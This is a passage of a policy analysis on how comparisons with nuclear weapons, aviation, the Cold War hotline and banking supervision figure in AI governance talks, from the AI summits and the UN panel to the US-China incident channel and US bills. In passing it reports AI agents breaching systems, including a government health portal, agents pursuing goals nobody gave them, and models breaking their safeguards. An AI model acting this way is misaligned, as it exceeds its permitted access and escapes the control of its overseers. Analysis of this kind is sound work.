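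A better experiment would recruit state legislators, legislative staff, agency officials and employees of AI companies. Before reading the comparisons, they would say how risky they think AI is and whether they support regulation, as respondents did for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. An experiment about a treaty could also ask about attitudes to security, to see whether the nuclear comparison moves hawks and doves in opposite directions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers military uses of AI, draws on an Ipsos survey with similar questions, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, about hawkish or dovish views and trust in the major powers. A separate group would say which measures they think fit each comparison, so the researchers would not have to guess, as they did with neighbourhood watch.

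Everyone would then read a briefing of the same length on the same real proposal, such as the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. The first group's briefing would contain no comparison, the second's would develop the nuclear comparison, and the third's would develop the aviation comparison. The fourth group would read both comparisons, made by two advocates who disagree. Participants would choose between a review run by the National Security Agency, a review run by a civilian regulator, and no compulsory review. They would then decide whether to sign a real letter to the committee considering the bill. Signing carries a risk because colleagues and donors can see it.

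The researchers could simulate bargaining more closely by pairing participants from different parties or professions and giving them an hour to agree on a text, with no rule adopted if they failed. If a shared comparison helped people agree on a preamble but not on who should run the review, that would support the loose-agreement account of how analogies build coalitions. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether any change of opinion had lasted.

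The main difficulty is finding enough participants. Suppose the comparisons produced a gap as large as the one between street patrols and education in 2015, 61 against 53.4 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.61 × 0.39 + 0.534 × 0.466] ÷ (0.61 − 0.534)² ≈ 660 people.

An experiment with four groups would need about 2,640 participants to detect a small effect. Congress has only 535 voting members, and recruiting that many state legislators would require more than a third of the roughly 7,400 in office. Detecting an effect as large as the first one in 2011 would require only about 110 people in each group. An experiment on legislators alone could therefore probably detect a large effect but would easily miss a small one, which could still decide the vote in a closely divided committee.

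## Negotiations between governments: where the framings met and parted

Governments have negotiated over AI safety at a series of summits since 2023, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between the United States and China. The texts they adopted rarely mention nuclear weapons, aircraft or pathogens. If a comparison helped produce an agreement, we would expect officials to have used it beforehand, and the agreement to contain something that the signatories' interests don't already explain.

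### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had quoted the extinction statement, which refers to pandemics and nuclear war. But the institution he proposed was a panel of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments.

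The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised to study the risks together and accepted that their national policies might differ. Self-interest explains well enough why they signed, since the text required almost nothing and China got to attend a meeting that some British politicians had wanted to exclude it from.

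The next day a smaller group that included the United States and the EU, but not China, endorsed government testing of new models before and after release. The organisers had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries, so China's absence doesn't prove that it refused. Six months later, however, Chinese officials attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign a ministerial statement about setting thresholds for severe risks. Support shrank as the texts became more specific, which is what the loose-agreement account predicts.

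At the Paris summit of February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. The British government complained that the text had too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

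Vance's comparison fitted a policy that was already in place. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI three weeks earlier, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed American investors with a cheap, capable model. The comparison made by the host, President Macron, did little to promote safety either. He cited the quick rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral as an example of how France would build data centres.

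The same American administration did sign the declaration at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration, which listed voluntary initiatives and created no binding duties. Sam Altman told the summit that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, while Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Washington could still sign because the declaration gave no international body any power. It also wanted to please India and keep it close to American technology, so the wording may not fully explain its decision.

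### The United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly created, without a vote, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is close to the IPCC's description of its own work. The similar wording is better evidence of borrowing than a general resemblance, because the drafters could have described an advisory panel in many other ways. But they copied a body that assesses a danger, rather than one that inspects or licenses anything. They also limited the panel to non-military AI.

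The arrangement suited most governments. It gave developing countries that will never build a frontier model a say in assessing the technology, and it did not require developers to open their laboratories. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American officials said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The US administration also distrusted climate diplomacy, so the design of the panel, a weak body modelled on climate science, may have contributed to the objection. However, the administration's general hostility to UN oversight would be enough to explain the vote.

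The Security Council has more power, but its permanent members can veto its decisions. Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council in September 2026, two days before the United States and China announced their own dialogue. Members could hear the two companies' warning without voting on a remedy. Any remedy would have needed the consent of the United States and China, whose companies lead the field.

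### A dialogue with two names

In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two governments had already held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, and agreed later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

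The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, he said the two sides would need shared procedures for dealing with uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

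On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next day China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two announcements are otherwise nearly identical in the passages reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but Beijing's text did not use the new term.

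The leaders also described their positions differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said that both countries should keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). A channel for incidents fit both positions because it did not require anyone to slow down.

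### The hotline as a precedent

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva agreed to set up a direct link. It was a teleprinter line, though popularly imagined as a red telephone, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit in reserve. The link carried text, which reduced the danger of a hasty or misheard remark, and each side wrote in its own language. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the Americans explained fleet movements that the Soviet Union might have misread.

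The hotline did not require either side to report particular events. A separate agreement in 1971 required each government to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. The AI channel, as Bessent described it, resembles the 1971 agreement more than the hotline. A government that has promised to report incidents needs to know which incidents count, in addition to having a working line.

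Journalists readily compared the proposed channel to a hotline. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* called it "a red telephone for the 21st century". There is little evidence that officials in either government made the same comparison. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that an unnamed American official likened the channel to the Washington-Moscow hotline. The official announcements did not make that comparison. Bessent spoke of "an incident line". In Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), he likened greater openness about AI to what countries want in any cross-border activity.

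The choice of negotiators also counts against the hotline as a model. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue belongs to the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which Bessent and He lead. The defence ministries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Governments deliberately copying a nuclear hotline would probably have started with that group.

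China and the United States also have discouraging experience with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing suspended a military line in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*. The Soviet hotline was valuable because both leaders wanted to hear from each other in an emergency. China has withdrawn contact when it is angry, which is when an AI channel would be most useful.

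### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes the steps to set up the channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

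Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His threshold would produce fewer reports than Triolo's and expose fewer company secrets, but it would exclude many near misses, from which aviation learned a great deal. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The distinction is sensible in principle, but investigators may not know which has occurred in the first hours of a cyberattack, and a government may hesitate to admit responsibility before it is sure.

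Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not require strategic trust, because both countries can acknowledge a shared vulnerability without it. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) uses the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation for a similar purpose. One rival makes a small concession and invites the other to match it, and each exchange makes a slightly larger one possible. The first concession could be a prompt report of a minor incident, provided the sender could disclose it without serious harm to itself.

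Andreas Kluth's list of Cold War metaphors includes a game that shows how much trust this takes. In the Stag Hunt, which Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, prefers to a race, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a rabbit alone. Let *S* be a hunter's share of the stag, *R* the value of the rabbit and *p* the chance that the other hunter cooperates. Cooperation pays when

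*p* × *S* > *R*, or *p* > *R* ÷ *S*.

If a hunter's share of the stag is worth four rabbits, he should cooperate when the chance that the other hunter will do so is above 25 per cent. An incident channel could raise that chance between governments by giving each some experience of the other's honesty. But this works only if both believe that cooperation is worth more than winning alone. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that he values winning alone more. If so, trust would not persuade him to slow down, though he could still want warnings of accidents.

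### What followed the September announcement

*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on 3 October that Washington had not yet proposed the notification process. Bessent claimed that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open-weight models were (The News International, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*). If he was right, their view of the danger had changed during the talks, but this is an American account of what Chinese officials thought.

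On 10 November Bessent widened the agenda, saying he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

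Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which went well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. China's state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In its readout, China also promised a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control the phrase usually describes a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, but Beijing applied it to the whole relationship.

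Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition and called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip limits, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

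The two sides set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be much harder to agree on than a channel, because they would affect companies on both sides before anything had gone wrong, and each government would want to know whether the other enforced them.

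The two governments' interests explain much of the result. Neither wants to mistake the other's runaway agent for an attack, and neither has to give up much for the promised channel. China also gained recognition as an equal and hoped to prevent further export controls. These interests explain the timing less well. The leaders had raised a dialogue before July, so the idea cannot have come from the Hugging Face breach, but the breach probably hastened the agreement and turned attention to incidents. Triolo's proposed trigger closely matches that breach.

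### Who belongs to the club

A non-proliferation framing, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, divides states into those that may hold a capability and those that may not. For AI, the United States would almost certainly be a holder and most developing countries would not, while China's status would depend on what the rule is meant to prevent.

When Bessent warned about weapons spreading to non-state actors, he counted China among the countries that hold the technology. Both governments lose if a criminal group can use a model to build a pathogen, much as both superpowers lost from the spread of the bomb in the 1960s. American chip controls, however, place China among the countries to be denied the technology. Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The same framing can therefore support a joint effort against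 terrorists and also provoke a trade dispute.

Chinese officials have argued for equal access since Bletchley, where the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with Washington but wanted the UN to play the central role. China also helped to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which brought together 29 countries in July 2026, according to Mills. Equal access serves China's interests, since its companies give away capable open-weight models and its government wants the support of countries that use them. Those countries' complaint about unequal access is still reasonable, because a country without a frontier developer may find its public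 services dependent on models that a foreign government can switch off, as American officials briefly did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

A bilateral channel could also seem exclusionary. VOA notes that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Australia is not part of the US-China channel, so the channel would not have entitled it to a warning.

The case for limiting spread does not depend on thinking some governments more virtuous than others. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the chances are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one disaster is

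1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5 per cent for five holders and 39 per cent for fifty. Countries without the model would suffer from many of those disasters as well. The calculation assumes that a disaster is equally likely wherever the model is held, and it leaves out the defensive value of wider access. A country that cannot examine a powerful model may also be less able to protect its hospitals from an attack that uses one.

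Supporters of limits could weaken the objection by controlling only particular dangerous capabilities and offering everyone else reliable access to the rest. Excluded countries would have good reason to ask for a guarantee, because the supplier could later withdraw access. They might also ask for a seat on the body that decides which capabilities are dangerous. China and the United States would both find that request hard to accept, because each has resisted outside authority over its own developers.

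### The European Union's route through product law

The European Union modelled its approach to AI on its laws for toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer must meet essential safety requirements before selling a product in the EU. It can usually do so by following a technical standard, and for riskier products an independent body checks compliance. National authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. The AI Act of 2024 applies this procedure to high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants.

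Under product law, a developer from California or Hangzhou may sell in Europe if its system meets the rules. The law does not divide countries into those that hold a technology and those that do not, and the EU needs no treaty to apply it. Product law also gives officials a familiar way to cooperate. The EU and the United States have recognised some of each other's product tests since the 1990s, and in 2022 they adopted a joint plan to develop common terms and measurements for trustworthy AI.

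But trade partners can regard a safety rule as a barrier. In Paris, Vance criticised European technology rules as a burden on American companies, and Washington has treated them as a subject for trade negotiations. Product law also leaves out much of what the United States discusses with China. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because member states keep those powers. It also largely exempts research before a product reaches the market, when some of the most worrying accidents may happen. McNamara traced the differences among American, European and Chinese rules to political culture, and expected the American ones to balance safety against innovation. The later changes in American policy under Trump suggest that elections can matter just as much.

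In September 2024, before that change, the Biden administration, the EU and Britain signed one binding text, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The negotiators excluded national security from it and gave each party considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies. As at the summits, flexible wording made the text easier to sign.

The EU had to go beyond ordinary product law to cover general-purpose models, which have no single use. Since August 2025 their developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google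 signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

These duties depend partly on capability and partly on computing power, so they are closer to the thresholds that arms controllers favour than the EU's starting point would suggest. They also give Europe something specific to offer in negotiations. Chinese and American officials who want to discuss pre-release testing can examine rules that already apply to companies from both countries, without first deciding whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

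### What agreement came with

| Episode | Who agreed | Comparisons in the discussion | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Pandemics and nuclear war; the climate panel | Cooperation on studying risks |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | The steam engine; Notre-Dame | Broad principles |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | The IAEA, from Altman | Voluntary initiatives |
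| UN panel, 2025–26 | Created without a vote; the US opposed the members | The climate panel | Scientific advice |
| US-China, September 2026 | Both governments, in separate statements | The Moscow hotline, mostly from journalists | Further talks and a channel with no public threshold |

Vague wording accompanied agreement more consistently than anything else. Every text that Washington and Beijing both accepted left the difficult questions open, though vagueness was not enough in Paris, where the United States refused a declaration that would have bound it to very little. Shared analogies seem to have mattered much less. Climate science influenced the form of the UN panel, and journalists used the hotline to explain the US-China channel quickly, but neither comparison seems to have brought a reluctant government into an agreement.

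A shared scare may help governments agree, although its effect depends on what frightens them. The release of GPT-4 and the warnings that followed drew interest to Britain's 2023 summit. DeepSeek's success before the Paris summit made American officials afraid of losing their lead. The breaches of 2026 gave Washington and Beijing a specific kind of accident to worry about, and their agreement covered such accidents. The New Delhi summit, which followed no comparable scare, drew the most signatories and required very little of them.

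## Developers and lawmakers in the United States: testing, licensing, chips and a ban

American developers have had to take public positions on particular bills, and the dates of those positions help show whether an analogy shaped a coalition. The analogy probably did not shape it if it appeared only after the sides had formed, or if it stayed the same while the speaker's demands changed.

### SB 1047 and the transparency laws

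California's SB 1047 would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and remain able to shut the model down, and it would have made them legally liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic criticised an early version, obtained amendments, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI would have had to comply.

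Andrew Ng's comparison with the electric motor was probably the opponents' most memorable. Among supporters, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues complained that dangerous AI faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. His objection resembles Ng's reasoning, but it is also an ordinary argument about product law, and the companies had their own reasons to oppose new liability.

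After the veto, state lawmakers sought weaker requirements. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to stop a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic helped pass it, along with the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI had urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

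Historical comparisons played little visible part in these campaigns. Amodei says he preferred disclosure in 2024 on practical grounds, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and a fixed list of precautions might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

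### Aircraft now, nuclear materials later

Amodei published his essay on 10 June 2026, together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. He argued that the evidence had changed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, convinced him that AI models now mattered to national security. He thought biological dangers might follow soon, and serious loss of control not long after.

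He compares AI at its current stage to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He therefore wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outside tester would examine each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

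The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft, regularly test their defences and report incidents promptly. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

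Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may stop resembling aircraft and come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as well as to public safety, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. He gives the example of a severe biological attack, where attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not propose a test for when AI has moved from one category to the other, so people can support his aviation-style rules today while disagreeing about how long those rules will be enough.

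He already uses the nuclear comparison in foreign policy, writing in the same essay that AI will reshape strategy as much as nuclear weapons did, and perhaps more. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and admit other countries that meet the group's standards, much like the "Chips for Peace" proposal. The two comparisons can coexist because the domestic rules deal with accidents and misuse, while the foreign policy deals with military power. Both also suit Anthropic, which could keep selling models that passed the tests and would face weaker Chinese competitors.

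In written testimony to the Senate in July 2023, Amodei likened future models to cars and airplanes and recommended safety tests before release. Anthropic then spent two years supporting disclosure laws. Since he was already using the aviation analogy in 2023, it does not explain why he asked for binding rules in 2026. The new evidence from Mythos is a plausible explanation. The politics had also improved, and Amodei remarks that a public backlash had made policymakers unusually open to action.

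### The executive order and OpenAI's evaluator

President Trump had signed his order on voluntary access eight days before the essay. NDTV Profit describes the order as a hands-off approach to the cybersecurity threats that AI raises. Amodei thanked the administration for an incremental step and asked for more. Many Democrats also called the order insufficient, according to Quartz. They and Amodei did not need a common analogy to agree that voluntary access was too weak.

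OpenAI published its own plan around the time of the order, so it cannot have been a reply to Amodei. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a model's deployment. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

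The first section proposed looking for two similar developers that use different analogies and take opposing positions. OpenAI and Anthropic come fairly close, since both sell access to closed models and they disagreed about the power to block. But Sam Altman compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023 and to the internet in 2025, so OpenAI has no single analogy to compare with Amodei's aircraft analogy. The companies also had different relations with the government, as by June the Pentagon had punished Anthropic and hired OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had more reason to fear an official veto, yet it proposed one. This is some evidence that Anthropic believed in the proposal, although the proposal's safeguards against favouritism would also have protected the company from hostile officials.

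### Who would bear the costs

Opponents often call such proposals regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, did so when Amodei renewed his call for legislation in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, makes the same charge against the nuclear comparison, which it says cast a few laboratories as the responsible stewards of a dangerous technology.

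The June thresholds don't support the simplest version of this charge. A small video start-up would almost certainly fall below them, and Anthropic and its largest rivals would bear the direct costs. A company that wanted to stifle start-ups would do better with rules that applied to everyone.

The burden would be heavier, relative to revenue, for a company that has just grown large enough to qualify. If testing, security and paperwork cost every covered developer $50 million a year, that would be 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.1 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Congress could ease this burden by phasing in the duties. Large open-weight developers would have a harder problem, because a company can't easily publish its weights and also meet a strict duty to protect them. How hard would depend largely on how the law defined protection.

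Anthropic's critics have better evidence in its lobbying than in the thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the company had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft of October 2026 that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. The description matches the draft Anthropic circulated, under which a judge would decide whether a model could be blocked.

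In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block any model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably risky. The October draft left out the power to refuse approval, which is central to aviation regulation. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft without proving that a crash is imminent. If the analogy had guided the drafting, this power would have been the feature most likely to survive.

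Bullock thinks the company wants to develop self-improving AI with as little democratic oversight as possible. But the draft would also make sense if the June export controls had made the company wary of officials. Neither explanation depends on the company wanting to shut out small rivals, since a weak blocking power protects small developers too. The record therefore suggests that the company was trying to limit constraints on itself more than to keep newcomers out.

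### Bank supervisors, an accord and a control rod

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Within days, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers also had to slow the improvement of their models. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face breach had also shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

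He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models too weak to be dangerous. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. The first step followed a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Banking is a closer analogy here than aviation, because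 an examiner who stays in the building can see what happens between formal tests, including work on models that the company never releases.

OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his own. Six researchers from METR have had near-employee access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger thezvi finds that the laboratories still hold back some access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Nvidia and Anthropic disagreed bitterly about chips, but the accord attracted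 both because it let the companies settle the details themselves.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the last day of the month Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, explains most of them:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, even if they never released it.
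- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for severe dangers, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, like bank examiners.
- A new model would have to wait before it could help to build its successor.
- A developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need matching safeguards and security before going further.

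Parekh observes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Amodei had previously considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, but now prefers thresholds based on capability. Chipmakers can accept this plan more easily because it doesn't directly limit their sales. The power to stop a training run goes well beyond the aviation model. It resembles biosafety controls, since it applies before anyone has released anything.

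For the fourth principle, Amodei would have Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which reactor operators insert to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. If each model must wait *w* days before it contributes to the next, the number of successive generations in a year cannot exceed

365 ÷ *w*

A 60-day wait would allow about six a year and a 90-day wait about four, however fast AI research becomes. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait, which exempts safety work, would allow 26.

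The limit doesn't restrict how much better each generation may be, and older models can keep doing research in the meantime. Reactor operators can insert control rods far enough to stop the reaction, whereas a fixed delay only spreads AI progress over a longer period. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI similarly argues in Common Dreams that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

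Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay of their own within hours. They proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. Developers would raise these limits only as safeguards proved effective. But Parekh notes that the essay specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that development should slow but still disagreed about who could make a company stop. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

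Amodei also wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That is hard to reconcile with the October draft. The election may have contributed to the change, because a company that expects strict regulation has reason to help write it. But the election can't fully explain the change, since Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September and Anthropic accepted some of the burden itself by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

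### Where supporters of testing part over a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compared the situation to a car heading for a cliff and said the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. China's vice-premier had also used the image of a car with brakes, but to argue for putting safeguards in place before going faster, so the same image can support opposite policies. The car comparison had no obvious role in bringing the bill's sponsors together. Sanders had long criticised the power of large companies, and the bill followed a series of incidents in which models from several developers broke their safeguards.

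Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would separate the objection about China from the other two. Someone who objects only because of China could support a pause under a treaty, while someone who trusts developers to make superintelligence safe would still oppose it.

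Supporters of a ban also disagree with Amodei about what tests can establish. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. Approving models one at a time would then let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", they write in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. They too call this regulatory capture, although unlike Le Pogam they want far stricter rules. If they are right, an aviation-style regulator for AI would be certifying models whose dangers it could not reliably measure. Legislators' trust in the tests will therefore affect whether they find the comparison with aircraft persuasive and whether they see much need for a ban.

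The two groups could vote together for compulsory testing. Supporters of a ban might accept it as a first step, and Amodei's principles might satisfy the Sanders-Casar bill's condition for ending its temporary pause. But the groups would disagree about the permanent prohibition, so sponsors who combined it with testing in one bill would lose people who support only testing. Polls that count the two groups together don't show this division.

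Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Parekh, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has promised to fight for aggressive action. But Trump keeps his veto, as Punto Informatico points out. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are more likely than a ban to attract those votes, because they also appeal to members who want the United States to lead in AI.

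### Nuclear weapons and Nvidia's chips

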